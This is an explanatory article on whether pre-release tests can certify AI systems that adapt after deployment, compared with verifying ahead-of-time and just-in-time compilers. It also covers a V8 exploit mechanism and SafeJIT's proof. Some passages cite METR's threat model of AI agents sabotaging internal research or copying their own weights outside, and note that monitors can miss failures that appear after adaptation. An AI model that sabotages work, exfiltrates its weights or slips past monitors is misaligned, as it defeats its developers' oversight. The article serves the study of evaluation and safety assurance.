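# Can Testing Before Release Certify an AI System That Keeps Adapting? A Comparison with Ahead-of-Time and Just-in-Time Compilation

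## What a test before release establishes, and how released systems change

In pre-release evaluation, developers and outside evaluators measure what an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software, and what it tends to do, such as refusing to write malware. The results describe the system on the day of the test. Many systems keep changing afterward, as a conversation grows longer, the product stores notes about its user, or, more rarely, training on live use alters the model itself. These changes may alter some of the properties that evaluators measured.

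Compiler engineers face a similar problem. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can execute. An ahead-of-time compiler does this before the program runs, so engineers can inspect the result first. A just-in-time compiler generates code while the program runs, in response to what the program is doing, so some of the code that will execute does not yet exist when engineers check the program before running it.

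### From training to release

A large language model computes its answers from its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved, fixed set of weights. The context is the text supplied for the current request: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents that the surrounding software has added. The model itself keeps nothing from one request to the next. Rijo (2026) writes in *Agent memory*, an explainer for the trade publication PPC Land, that "every apparent act of remembering is engineering around the model." With stored memory, software saves text in files or a database, searches it when a new task begins, and copies the best matches into the context.

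Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez's post for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, explains why the freezing matters. Suppose a government safety institute tests model M and writes a report on it, and the developer then deploys M. Users can learn something from the report because they are using the model that was tested. If the developer later trains a new version, evaluators can test that version before its release. But if the weights change during use, users will be using M′ and then M″ while the report still describes M. Better tests would not solve this problem, because even a perfect report on M would describe only M.

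Outsiders mostly take it on trust that the deployed model is the one that was tested. Barez concedes that developers reveal little about how often they update a deployed model. The same assumption underlies monitors, the programs developers use to scan a deployed system's inputs, outputs or written reasoning for signs of trouble. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers calibrate these monitors on pre-release evaluations. A monitor may therefore miss a failure that appears only after the system has changed.

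A model can cause harm before its release, even if it never changes afterwards. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes several ways this can happen. Thieves can steal the model's weights, and employees can misuse it in secret. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, could sabotage research inside the company or copy their own weights to outside machines. A test run after internal use has begun cannot prevent harm that has already occurred, and no test prevents theft. METR considers pre-release testing probably necessary, but also wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, secure the weights and monitor what happens in-house.

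### What a passed test supports

Suppose evaluators send a checkpoint 1,000 requests for malware and it refuses every one. They have measured one property on a sample of inputs, in one state of the system. *State* here means the context, stored memory and weights, which together determine how the system responds to its next input. How far the evaluators can generalise from the sample depends on how they chose it.

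If a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weak spots, wrote the requests by hand, the refusals are test evidence. They may be very good evidence if the team was skilled, but they don't give a probability of failure on other requests, and Barez notes that nobody can test every prompt.

A statistical bound requires a random sample. Suppose the 1,000 requests are drawn independently from the malware requests that users will make, and let q be the true failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)^1000, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 0.003. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the checkpoint fails on no more than about 0.3% of such requests. With n clean trials, the limit is roughly 3/n. A service that received a million such requests a day could still fail on 3,000 of them without contradicting the test. The bound also no longer holds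 if users change how they ask, as an attacker will.

A proof establishes, without sampling, that no possible output violates a property for any input in a defined set. This requires a formal definition of the property. One exists for "This routine returns the list in ascending order, with nothing added or lost," but proving "This assistant does not help with malware" would first require formal definitions of malware and help.

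All three kinds of result, as described, apply to a single fixed state of the system. Testing a million requests instead of a thousand, or replacing the tests with a proof, covers more inputs but no other states. A claim about an adapting system also needs a specified set of states and some reason to think the system will stay within it. Here, to *certify* a system means to justify a claim that it has a particular property in specified states and under specified conditions. A certificate for one checkpoint with an empty context can be sound, but its scope is very narrow.

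Such a claim is much easier to refute than to establish. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a single run of a system that keeps learning can reveal a pattern of behaviour that the system settles into, but showing that no other patterns exist requires a statement about the entire space of states. Even after a thousand harmless runs, a rare sequence of inputs could still lead to bad behaviour.

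### Four levels of adaptation

Pacchiardi and colleagues also write z(s,t) for the system's state after turn t of session s, where a turn is one exchange and each session has its own context window. The system draws its output from the probability distribution p(· | z(s,t), x), which depends on both the state and the input x. An update rule then produces the next state from the input, the output and any feedback. The system's outputs can affect its later inputs, because users react to them and an agent may choose its own next step. Two copies of the same release can therefore come to behave differently even if they started with similar users.

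A system is frozen if z(s,t) = z(0,0) for every s and t, so the same question gets the same distribution of answers no matter who asks it or when. The ordinary test before release measures p(· | z(0,0), x). Its result applies to later use only to the extent that later states behave like z(0,0) on the property tested.

The state z = (c, m, θ) consists of the context c, the stored memory m and the weights θ. The paper's levels differ in which of these can change.

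| Level | What changes in use | What the next session starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | The released state, z(0,0) |
| In-context (CL1) | c | The released state again |
| Storage-based (CL2) | m | Released weights plus whatever the store now holds |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | θ | Changed weights |

Real systems combine levels, and a product with stored memory nearly always adapts in context too. "Frozen" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday use, so a chatbot with fixed weights that takes account of the last three messages is at the in-context level rather than frozen.

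Barez's running example, an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, can pass through all four. When frozen, CodeBot handles each request separately. A developer asks for a function that reads dates, gets one built on an outdated library, and points out the mistake, but CodeBot uses the same library on the next request. This frustrates the developer, but it makes CodeBot easier to evaluate because the system doesn't change between requests.

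At the in-context level, the correction stays in the conversation, and the next function uses the right library. The rest of the conversation stays too, so if the developer has spent fifty turns analyzing a virus sample, those turns affect how CodeBot treats the fifty-first request. Closing the session empties c and returns CodeBot to z(0,0).

With storage, CodeBot can save a note that this team uses the newer library and runs its tests before every commit. A new session the following week loads the note. Two teams that installed the same release in January may have noticeably different assistants by March, even though the weights are identical. If a note is wrong or harmful, someone can delete it from the file.

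At the parameter level, each suggestion that a developer accepts or rejects adjusts CodeBot's weights. Barez describes a hypothetical case in which this weakens CodeBot's refusals without an attacker. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so training that rewards satisfied users also rewards giving in to objections. After thousands of interactions, CodeBot refuses less than it did when evaluators tested it. Repair is difficult for real models too, because there is no line of code to delete and nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

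Storage and weights can change separately for each user or centrally for everyone. Separate changes multiply the number of states a certificate would have to cover. Central changes keep that number small, but a bad update reaches every user.

### Whether memory counts as learning

Researchers disagree about which of these changes count as *continual learning*. Barez uses the term only for changes to the weights and explicitly excludes stored memory and retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a document collection and copies the results into the context. Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, count both, along with in-context adaptation. They exclude a user's one-off retraining of a model and a provider's release of a new version because these require a deliberate act and do not follow automatically from experience.

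The researcher Stephanie Chan's position falls between the two. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan's slides from February 2026, lists in-context learning, retrieval and rewritable text memory as incomplete solutions to continual learning. Most current methods learn in a single step and do not accumulate what they learn, and the memory mechanisms are poor compared with the brain's. Chan still uses in-context learning as a current example of "weak continual learning" when warning that nobody can assume test results at release will hold for a changing model.

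Part of the dispute is about whether c and m count as part of the model or as input to it. With θ fixed, the model is a fixed function, and if c and m are treated as extra input, M has never changed and Barez's identity between the tested and the deployed model holds. But evaluators would then have to sample stored memories as well as requests. Under either description, the system is untested with the notes that a team will have built up by December, because evaluators in January do not have them.

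Barez's distinction matters for repair, since people can read and delete text. The wider definition is more useful for deciding whether an old test result still applies, because a note in a file can change an answer just as a new weight can. *Adaptation* therefore means any change in a released system's behaviour, at any level, that comes from what it encounters in use.

### What products did in late 2026

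Any assistant that can hold a conversation adapts in context, and storage-based adaptation has also become common. ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024, mostly for facts that users asked it to keep. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), a background process began to curate memories from past chats a year later, and in June 2026 the company started to roll out a more capable version, first to paying subscribers in the United States. The company says the task is to serve hundreds of millions of users over several years. A single checkpoint can therefore run with an enormous number of different values of m, and evaluators will examine almost none of them. OpenAI assesses the feature by its usefulness, checking whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences and keeps its information current.

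Rijo reports comparable features in Google's Gemini, which stores saved information and can refer to past chats, and Anthropic's Claude, which keeps a separate memory for each project. All three assistants offer a temporary mode that neither reads nor writes memory, which is probably the closest an ordinary user can get to the state with an empty store. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a memory directory for each project and loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index at the start of every session. CodeBot at the storage level therefore fairly describes software that people already use.

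Such additions can change measured performance considerably. Rijo reports that in an internal Anthropic test on search tasks, performance rose 39% above the baseline when Claude could keep notes in files and software cleared the results of earlier tool calls. Clearing alone raised it by 29%. Both tools change the text the model receives, not the model itself. A score for the model alone would therefore have been a poor guide to the system's search performance with these tools. The figures do not measure refusals or other safety properties.

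Sessions are also becoming a weaker boundary. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide published in November, describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Between sessions, Claude can review its logs, correct mistakes and write new notes, a process that Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) calls "dreaming". The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) that Anthropic's definition of agent memory excludes weight changes, in-context learning and the summaries that let a long conversation continue in a new window. That definition closely matches the storage-based level. Anthropic (2026) nonetheless says in a conference session listing that memory and dreaming turn its managed agents into "self-learning systems".

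"Dreaming" at OpenAI and Anthropic changes m, but in Google's research it changes the weights, θ. Google Research's *The sleep framework* (2026), published on October 27, describes a model that is "awake" at some times and "asleep" at others. While awake, the model handles inputs and holds new information in short-term memory. While asleep, it takes no new input, and the method writes that information into long-term parameters, partly by adding new ones to avoid overwriting old knowledge. Then, in the "dreaming" stage, the model generates practice examples, filters them and trains on them, as IT之家 explains in *告别知识截止日* (2026).

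Google's method was still research that autumn. In the same IT之家 report, Google described mainstream models as largely static once deployed, and Forrester's newsletter on the work, *Google's Next Update Won't Touch the Index, and Nobody Will Announce It* (2026), discusses the consequences "if it ships". Some narrower products do update their models' weights based on live use. The best-documented case is autocomplete in the code editor Cursor, which is updated every 1.5 to 2 hours according to *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026).

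## How ahead-of-time and just-in-time compilers work and how each is verified

An ahead-of-time (AOT) compiler, like the standard ones for the language C, produces a file of machine code. Machine code consists of simple instructions that a processor executes, such as adding two numbers or loading a value from memory. Every user runs the same bytes that the engineers examined.

An AOT compiler works almost entirely from the source text. This is rarely a problem in C, because the programmer must declare each variable's type, such as a 32-bit integer. JavaScript, the language of web pages, has no such declarations. In `x + y`, the operands may be numbers on one call and text on the next, and the plus sign adds numbers but joins text. Code generated in advance must therefore allow for every case each time it evaluates the expression. In *Correctness of Speculative Optimizations with Dynamic Deoptimization*,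 Flückiger, Scherer and colleagues (2018) describe a short loop that rotates the elements of an array. One pass takes 210 instructions in the general form, and 13 if the compiler can assume the values are integers.

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler can use the types that have appeared during the run, but engineers no longer have a fixed compiled file. Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie (2023) explain in *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* that the program executing at a given moment depends on the optimisations made so far. Two people who use the same web page differently may therefore run different machine code.

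Developers can recover part of the speed ahead of time by recording a profile during trial runs and compiling for the types that appear in it. But the profile covers only those runs, and the code still has to work when a user's run is different.

### A loop that meets a decimal number

Consider a JavaScript function that adds up an array:

```
function sum(a) {
  let s = 0;
  for (let i = 0; i < a.length; i++) s = s + a[i];
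  return s;
}
```

Suppose a page calls it once, with 1,000 numbers. The first 700 are integers and the 701st is 0.5. The details below follow the small engine that *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes. Browser engines use the same mechanisms with more stages.

The engine first translates the function into bytecode, a compact list of steps such as "fetch element i" and "add". An interpreter runs these steps one at a time, using general routines that handle any type. This is slow, but execution starts immediately. The interpreter also collects type feedback, a record of the types each operation has handled. After a few passes, the record for the addition in `sum` contains only "integer".

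Compiling takes time, so it is worth doing only for *hot* functions, those that run a lot. SafeJIT compiles a function after 200 calls or 200 jumps back to the top of a loop. The page has called `sum` only once, but the loop reaches 200 jumps during that call.

The compiler now speculates by generating code that assumes the addition will keep receiving integers. SafeJIT stores every value in 64 bits and can recognise an integer by its tag, the top 16 bits. The code for `s + a[i]` checks both tags, performs a single 32-bit addition and checks that the result fits in 32 bits. The compiler omits any of these quick checks, called guards, if it can work out the result in advance. For example, if the code has already checked that `i` is an integer before comparing it with the array's length, it need not check again before adding 1.

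If the feedback for an operation is empty, the interpreter has never reached it, so the compiler generates only an exit back to the interpreter at that point. On a benchmark that finds prime numbers, this raised the speedup over the interpreter from 1.3 times to about 20 times.

The machine code now exists, but the interpreter is still in the middle of the loop. If the engine waited for `sum` to return, the new code might never run, since the page may not call the function again. The engine therefore uses on-stack replacement, which switches a running function from one version of its code to another. It takes the current values of `a`, `s` and `i` from the interpreter's frame (the memory that holds the function's variables) and enters the machine code at the top of the loop, so the next 500 or so passes run fast.

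When `i` reaches 700, the code fetches 0.5. The tag doesn't match, so the guard fails before the addition and the machine code jumps to an exit that the compiler prepared for this case. The exit writes the values in processor registers back to the frame, records the next bytecode step and returns control to the interpreter, a process called deoptimisation. The interpreter then performs the addition with its general routine and gets the right total. A user would notice a brief slowdown at most.

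The feedback now lists both integers and decimals. SafeJIT discards the old machine code and, when the function becomes hot again, compiles a version that converts integers to floating-point numbers before doing the arithmetic. By default, after deoptimising a function eight times, SafeJIT runs it only in the interpreter. The user can change this limit.

The more general version is often slower, so the history of a run can affect its later speed. In *Deoptless*, Flückiger, Krynski and colleagues (2022) gave a similar function decimals, then integers, then complex numbers, then decimals again. With ordinary deoptimisation, the last phase was much slower than the first, although both used decimals. *Deoptless* avoids this by keeping several specialised versions and switching directly between them.

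Some assumptions don't need to be checked each time the compiled code runs. For example, a Java compiler may assume that no subclass replaces a certain method. Only loading a new class can make this false, so the engine checks each class as it loads and discards any code that relied on the assumption if it no longer holds. This adds almost no overhead while the assumption holds, but it is safe only if the engine detects every event that can make the assumption false.

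### Why the JIT is a target

In a browser, the attacker writes the program. By choosing what the program does, the attacker chooses the type feedback that the compiler receives. The generated code runs directly on the processor, so a wrongly removed guard can let the code read or write memory it should never touch.

*JS Engine Security in 2025* (Groß, 2025) gives an example. A function takes an index and a second value. It returns early if the index lies outside an array, converts the second value to a number, and then reads the array at the index. The compiler would normally check the index again before the read, but it removes this check because the function has already made it. However, converting a value to a number in JavaScript can run code that an attacker supplied. If that code empties the array, the read goes past the array's end.

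Rewriting the compiler in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not prevent this, as the developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, explain in *The V8 Sandbox* (2024). The damage comes from the code the compiler generates when its analysis is wrong. The compiler itself makes no illegal access to memory, so making it memory-safe would not help.

A missing deoptimisation can be just as dangerous. In September 2021 Google patched CVE-2021-30632, a V8 flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Mo reconstructs the cause in *CVE-2021-30632*. V8 gives each object a *map*, which describes the object's properties and their positions in memory. The attack uses a function `store`, which assigns an object to the global variable `x`, and a function `load`, which reads the property `b` of `x`.

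1. The engine compiles `store` while `x` holds an object with one property, `a`. The code contains a guard that accepts only objects with that layout.
2. The script adds a property `b` to the object in `x`, which gives it a new layout. This should have caused the engine to discard the compiled `store`. But V8 had marked the old layout as unstable, and in that case the compiler did not register the dependency that triggers deoptimisation.
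3. The engine compiles `load` on the assumption that `x` has the new layout.
4. The script passes `store` an object with the old layout. The guard passes, because the old layout is exactly what it tests for.
5. `load` looks for `b` in an object that has no `b`, and reads whatever is at that position.

No guard fails in this sequence because the compiled `store` never tests the stale assumption, which was about `x` itself. V8's developers had considered the unstable case and explained in a comment why they thought it was safe. Since the patch, the compiler does not optimise such a store if the layout is unstable. According to GitHub's *Chrome in-the-wild bug analysis*, the flaw could let an attacker run code in the process that displays web pages.

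In a Microsoft count cited by Ebner, about 45% of the V8 vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE register since 2019 were related to the JIT. In 2021, attackers exploited fourteen Chrome flaws before a patch was available, and six of these zero-days were in V8. Of the 97 zero-days that Google tracked across the industry in 2023, 19 were in browsers, including 9 in JavaScript engines.

Estimates of the JIT's share of actual attacks vary. V8's developers attribute 60% of the Chrome exploits caught from 2021 to 2023 to flaws in V8, and say that roughly half of exploited V8 bugs have historically affected one of its compilers. Together, these figures imply a share of about 30%. Malwarebytes' *Edge's Super Duper Secure Mode benchmarked* (2021) put the JIT's share of Chrome exploits at more than half. The periods differ and the sample of a few dozen attacks is small, but either figure is high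 for one browser component.

V8 was still a target in 2026, with flaws that included the sixth exploited Chrome zero-day of the year, according to *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw* (Constantin, 2026), and the seventh, according to *Google fixes the seventh actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026* (Paganini, 2026). A flaw in V8 is not necessarily in its JIT compiler, because V8 also includes a parser, an interpreter and a garbage collector, which frees unused memory.

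Some browsers let users at risk turn off the JIT. Apple's Lockdown Mode and the strict level of enhanced security in Microsoft's Edge turn it off for all sites except those the user exempts. Edge's balanced level turns it off only for unfamiliar sites. Without the JIT, heavy computations take 1.5 to 10 times as long, or more. Groß warns that half as many bugs does not mean half as many exploits, since an attacker needs only one that works. Groß's data also suggest that turning off only V8's optimising compilers might remove most of the JIT's risk with less slowdown. V8 would still have its baseline JIT, which compiles code quickly and simply and is rarely the source of exploitable bugs.

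V8's developers have also built a sandbox, which is meant to confine memory corruption to one region of the process. They assume that an attacker can already read and write everything inside that region. It slows V8 by about 1%, and an attacker usually needs another flaw to get out. The sandbox makes a compiler bug less useful to an attacker, but it is no evidence that the compiler is correct.

### Ways to gain assurance

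Engineers can gain assurance about generated code in three main ways. They can prove the compiler correct for every program it may receive, check each piece of output before it runs, or insert guards that test the code's assumptions as it runs and fall back to a general version when a guard fails.

#### Proving the compiler correct

CompCert, an AOT compiler for C, is the standard example of a compiler with a correctness proof. By its correctness theorem, anything the compiled program can visibly do, including what it prints and whether it terminates, is something the source program could do. If the source program itself goes wrong, for example by reading outside an array, the compiled program has to match it only up to that point.

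The proof relates states of the source program to states of the compiled program, where s ≈ t means that compiled state t correctly represents source state s. The starting states are related in this way. The proof then shows that if s ≈ t and the source takes a step to s′, the compiled program can reach some t′ with s′ ≈ t′ while producing the same visible events. The relation is therefore an invariant, and it holds throughout a run of any length without anyone examining the run. CompCert works in several passes, each with its own proof, and chaining these proofs together gives the overall theorem.

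A JIT compiler is harder to verify in this way. CompCert can be written as a mathematical function that takes a program and returns another, but a JIT also has to write new instructions into memory and jump to them, while two versions of the program share the same data. Barrière and colleagues built FM-JIT on CoreJIT, their earlier verified JIT, which speculates and deoptimises in an intermediate language between source and machine code. FM-JIT calls CompCert's later passes during the run to produce machine code, and its correctness proof reuses their proofs unchanged. They proved that whatever FM-JIT does when it executes a program, the program itself could have done.

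FM-JIT's proof covers any method of choosing what to compile. Poor suggestions from the profiler, which watches the run and suggests functions to compile, will make the program slower but no less correct. Such a proof does not require predicting a system's experience, as long as that experience can affect only choices among safe options. Unlike CoreJIT, however, FM-JIT does not add speculation to a program, though it can compile speculation that is already there. Its users must also trust the assembler and the C routines that install code and manage the stack.

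Jitterbug applies formal proof to JIT compilers already in use. The Linux kernel can load small programs written in a language called eBPF, and its JIT compilers translate them to machine code. Jitterbug verifies these compilers one instruction at a time and has found many bugs in them. Verifying them is easier than verifying a JavaScript JIT compiler because eBPF has no changing types and its compilers do not speculate.

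#### Checking each output

In translation validation, a separate program compares the compiler's input with its output and looks for a difference in meaning. TurboTV does this for individual transformations in TurboFan, V8's optimising compiler. It encodes the comparison as a logical formula, which an automatic solver can search for an input that makes the two versions behave differently. VeriWasm checks the narrower property that machine code compiled AOT from WebAssembly, another language for web programs, cannot leave its sandbox.

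The checker does not need to know how the compiler works, so developers can change the compiler without redoing a large proof. But a JIT compiles code while the user waits, and the check must finish before that code runs, so a slow check could take more time than the faster code saves. As Ebner points out, checking one translation proves nothing about the other programs the compiler might emit.

With proof-carrying code, the producer does most of the work of verification. The compiler supplies its output with a formal proof that the code obeys a stated safety rule, and the recipient runs a small checker on the proof. This check is usually quick, even though the proof may be hard to find. The recipient has to trust the checker and the rule, but not the compiler. If the compiler cannot supply a valid proof, the recipient rejects the code, even if it is safe.

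#### Guarding assumptions and falling back

Guards allow a compiler to use an assumption that nobody can prove in advance, such as "the next element will be an integer". Someone still has to show that the guard tests the right condition and that the fallback can take over correctly. Flückiger and colleagues designed sourir, a small intermediate language, to make this reasoning explicit. Sourir writes each speculation as an instruction:

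`assume condition else target [variables]`

If the condition holds, execution continues with the next instruction. Otherwise, execution jumps to the target, a position in a less optimised version of the function. The list in brackets gives the value of each variable there. For `sum`, the condition would be that the fetched element is an integer, and the list would carry over `a`, `s` and `i`. If the compiler had removed a variable because its value was always 32, the list would restore it as 32.

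Sourir's correctness depends on two invariants. All versions of a function must have the same visible behaviour, and deoptimising must give the right result even when the condition assumed by the optimised code holds. Flückiger and colleagues give the example of a function that prints its argument `x`. Its optimised version assumes a condition that never fails, but if it did fail, the fallback would set `x` to 42. No test of the function can reveal the mistake, because execution never reaches the fallback. It becomes a bug once someone strengthens the condition so that it can fail. When both invariants hold, a compiler can add conditions without changing the program's behaviour.

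Sourir is a tool for reasoning about JIT compilers and does not generate machine code. V8's developers told the Sourir team that the tool's correctness arguments could be carried over to V8.

| System | When it generates code | Speculation | What the proof establishes | Where the proof stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Before the run | No | Output behaves as the source allows | Assembly code |
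| Sourir | A model of code made during the run | Yes | Selected optimisations preserve behaviour | Intermediate language |
| CoreJIT | During the run | Yes | Execution behaves as the source allows | Intermediate language |
| FM-JIT | During the run | Only if already in the program | Execution behaves as the source allows | Assembly code |
| Jitterbug | When the kernel loads a program | No | Each instruction is translated correctly | A model of the compiler's C code |
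| SafeJIT | During the run | Yes | The engine never crashes | Bytes of the executable file |

### SafeJIT: a proof about code that does not exist yet

SafeJIT combines a proof about the compiler with guards that check its assumptions. The engine is about 6,500 lines of C and supports a subset of JavaScript. Ebner compares SafeJIT's proof with a recent one about xv6, a small operating system whose code was final when its proof was finished. SafeJIT's proof also has to cover machine code that is generated only when someone runs a program, which makes up much of the code the engine executes.

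#### The theorem

Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, has checked the theorem. With the notation slightly simplified, it reads:

∀ argv, fs, σ₀: Init(argv, fs, σ₀) → ∀ c: Reach(σ₀, c) → NotStuck(c)

Here argv is the command line, fs is the contents of the file system, and σ₀ is a state of the computer just after Linux has loaded SafeJIT with that command line and file system. Reach(σ₀, c) means that execution can get from σ₀ to c. NotStuck(c) means that in c the engine either has exited or can take another step. The theorem therefore covers every state that any run can reach.

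Ebner's model of the computer has no next step in any situation where a real process would crash, such as executing an illegal instruction or touching memory that Linux has not assigned. It also has no next step if the processor would fetch outdated instructions after the JIT has written new ones. Proving that SafeJIT never gets stuck therefore proves that none of these things happens.

JavaScript does not appear in the formula because the program is a file named on the command line, so "every command line and every file system" includes every program an attacker could write. Type feedback does not appear either, because it arises during the run and the theorem covers all reachable states.

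#### The model and the binary

Inside the proof, feedback has to be explicit. Ebner's development includes a model of the JIT compiler, a function in Lean that takes a piece of bytecode and its feedback and returns a list of machine instructions. The proof then has two parts:

- For every well-formed function and every combination of feedback, any code that the model returns is safe to run. This holds for entry at the beginning and at every point where on-stack replacement may enter.
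- The compiler inside the executable file writes into memory exactly the instructions that the model returns.

The safety part of the proof handles one bytecode step at a time. Each lemma assumes a frame in which every variable holds a valid value, and shows that the generated instructions either finish with another such frame or leave through a deoptimisation exit in a state the interpreter can accept. For the loop in `sum`, these lemmas cover the entry after 200 passes, the additions, and the exit when 0.5 arrives. They also cover every other array, including one an attacker designed to make the guards fail at the worst moment.

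Guards shorten the proof. On RISC-V, one of the two processor families that SafeJIT supports, the compiler analyses each loop to guess which variables will keep the same type. Ebner did not verify this analysis. Instead, the generated code uses guards to check the guesses when it enters the loop, unless the route it took already establishes them, and deoptimises if a guess is wrong. Only the placement of the guards needed a proof, so developers could replace the analysis without affecting safety.

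SafeJIT also never changes machine code after installing it. New feedback can only lead to a new version. The engine writes the instructions into a fresh area of memory, then makes that area executable and no longer writable, so what was proved about the instructions remains true for as long as they exist.

#### Crashes and wrong answers

The theorem establishes that SafeJIT does not crash, but not that it runs JavaScript correctly. An engine that returned 5 for 2 + 2 or looped forever could still satisfy the theorem.

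Because of this weaker goal, the proof does not need to show that the compiler's conclusions about integers are true. If the compiler wrongly concluded that 0.5 was an integer, the generated code would add meaningless bits to the total and label the result as an integer. The answer would be wrong, but every value in the frame would still be valid. The proof does need to show that the compiler's conclusions about arrays are true, because the generated code reads an array's length and location without further checks, and treating another object as an array could corrupt memory.

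The theorem as stated allows even some memory errors, such as writing to the wrong object in memory that the engine is allowed to change. The proof's internal invariants rule these out by requiring every pointer to refer to a live object of the right kind, but the theorem does not include this requirement. Ebner tested correctness separately by running eleven programs and comparing their output with their output in Node.js, which uses V8 to run JavaScript outside a browser. Each program ran with four compilation settings, including one that forced frequent deoptimisation.

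An engine whose JIT always abandoned compilation would also be safe, but the JIT would not speed up programs. SafeJIT's JIT ran benchmark programs 2 to 25 times as fast as its interpreter on emulated RISC-V and 2.6 to 9.3 times as fast on x86-64, the processor family used in most PCs.

#### What the proof takes on trust

Every proof about a real machine starts from assumptions about that machine. SafeJIT's *trusted base*, the parts that must be right for the theorem to mean what it appears to, includes:

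- formal models of the RISC-V and x86-64 processors
- a model of how Linux loads a program, assigns memory and answers its requests
- Lean's proof checker and a checker for some automated steps
- on x86-64, a script that extracts the program from the executable file

The C compiler is not on the list, because the proof is about the bytes it produced. Floating-point arithmetic is not on the list either, because the proof holds whatever bits those operations return. The engine checks the results before using them in a way that could be dangerous.

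Two bugs survived the first version of the proof because the trusted model contained the same mistakes as the program. The first involved the instruction cache, where a RISC-V processor keeps recently used instructions. After writing new code, a program must call Linux to clear outdated entries. SafeJIT made the call but didn't check whether it succeeded, so it would have run the code even if the call had failed. The original model had no instruction cache, so the missing check could not cause an error there.

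The other bug was that SafeJIT stores an object's address in only 48 bits. The model included the assumption that Linux addresses would always be below 2³⁸, but on some RISC-V machines they can go up to 2⁵⁶. SafeJIT would have cut off the top bits of any address longer than 48 bits and accessed the wrong memory.

Neither testing nor the proof had exposed these problems. Ebner asked an AI agent based on a different model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both problems within minutes. Once the model of the computer was more accurate, the old proof failed at the places where the program needed to change. SafeJIT now discards new code if the cache request fails and refuses addresses of 2⁴⁷ or above.

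#### The cost of the proof

The two proofs, one for each processor family, contain about 485,000 lines of Lean, or 75 for each line of C. AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the engine and the proofs in four weeks. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years, including developing its tools. Ebner set the goals and steered the agents with about 180 prompts, 68 of which encouraged them to continue. He did not have to read most of the Lean code, because the proof checker had checked it. A person still has to examine the theorem, the axioms and the trusted base, which is where the two bugs were.

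The proof of SafeJIT's initial version took 45 lines of Lean for each line of C, and the ratio rose as the agents added optimisations to the JIT. A browser's engine would need a larger proof, since SafeJIT lacks several basic features of JavaScript, including exceptions, and handles only one task at a time. Ebner expects most missing language features to require more proofs of the same kind. Verifying an optimising compiler like V8's would be a much larger job, and most bugs in production JITs occur in such compilers.

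## Where learning after release resembles run-time compilation and where it does not

SafeJIT's proof covers machine code that the compiler has not yet generated. Evaluators of an adapting AI system need a similar claim, justified at release, about states the system will reach months later. How much they can borrow from compiler verification depends on how closely the parts of the AI system correspond to those of a just-in-time compiler.

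| JIT engine | Adapting AI system | Example in CodeBot |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Update rule | The procedure that saves notes or adjusts weights |
| Type feedback | User data | Corrections, accepted and rejected suggestions |
| Generated code | Adapted state | The notes and weights in March |
| Guard | Run-time check | A filter that scans each suggestion for malware |
| Interpreter | Tested checkpoint | The version that evaluators examined in January |

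### What carries over

In both cases, what users will eventually run does not exist at the time of the test, and outsiders influence what it will be. A web page's author can steer the type feedback, and CodeBot's users choose which suggestions to accept. Anyone who can put text in a file that CodeBot reads can also try to get that text saved as a note. Harm can arise even without an attacker. In Barez's hypothetical example, CodeBot becomes better at exploiting software because security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons. A certificate therefore has to hold for unusual and hostile experience as well as typical experience.

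The most useful similarity is in the method of proof. Ebner proved SafeJIT's compiler safe for any feedback. If engineers could likewise prove that an update rule produces only states with some property, they could guarantee that property without predicting what users will do.

### A learning component with a complete guarantee

Speculative decoding, a widely used AI technique, already has such a proof. A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token normally takes a full pass through the model. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them all in a single pass. According to *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), "the output distribution is guaranteed to stay the same" as if the target model had worked alone.

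Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives to token x, and q(x) the probability that the draft model gives it. The system accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The overall chance of producing x is min(p(x), q(x)) by acceptance plus max(0, p(x) − q(x)) by replacement, which equals p(x).

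For example, suppose the target gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.3, while the draft gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The system accepts every drafted A, which gives A 0.4. It accepts half of the drafted Bs, which gives B 0.3, and replaces the other half with A, which raises A to 0.7. The final probabilities match the target's.

The proof works for any q, so the draft model can keep learning after release without affecting the guarantee. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training*, built Aurora, which trains the draft model on live traffic and swaps in new versions without interrupting the service. Operators can start with an untrained draft model, because a poor one may slow the service down but can't change the distribution of the text. Aurora ran recently released models about 1.5 times as fast from the first day, and its adapting draft models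 were about 1.25 times as fast as well-trained static ones. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) describes ATLAS, a production system that also updates a draft model on live traffic. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Drafts Evolve*, proved a lower bound on the speedup, which rises as the draft model learns to predict the target better.

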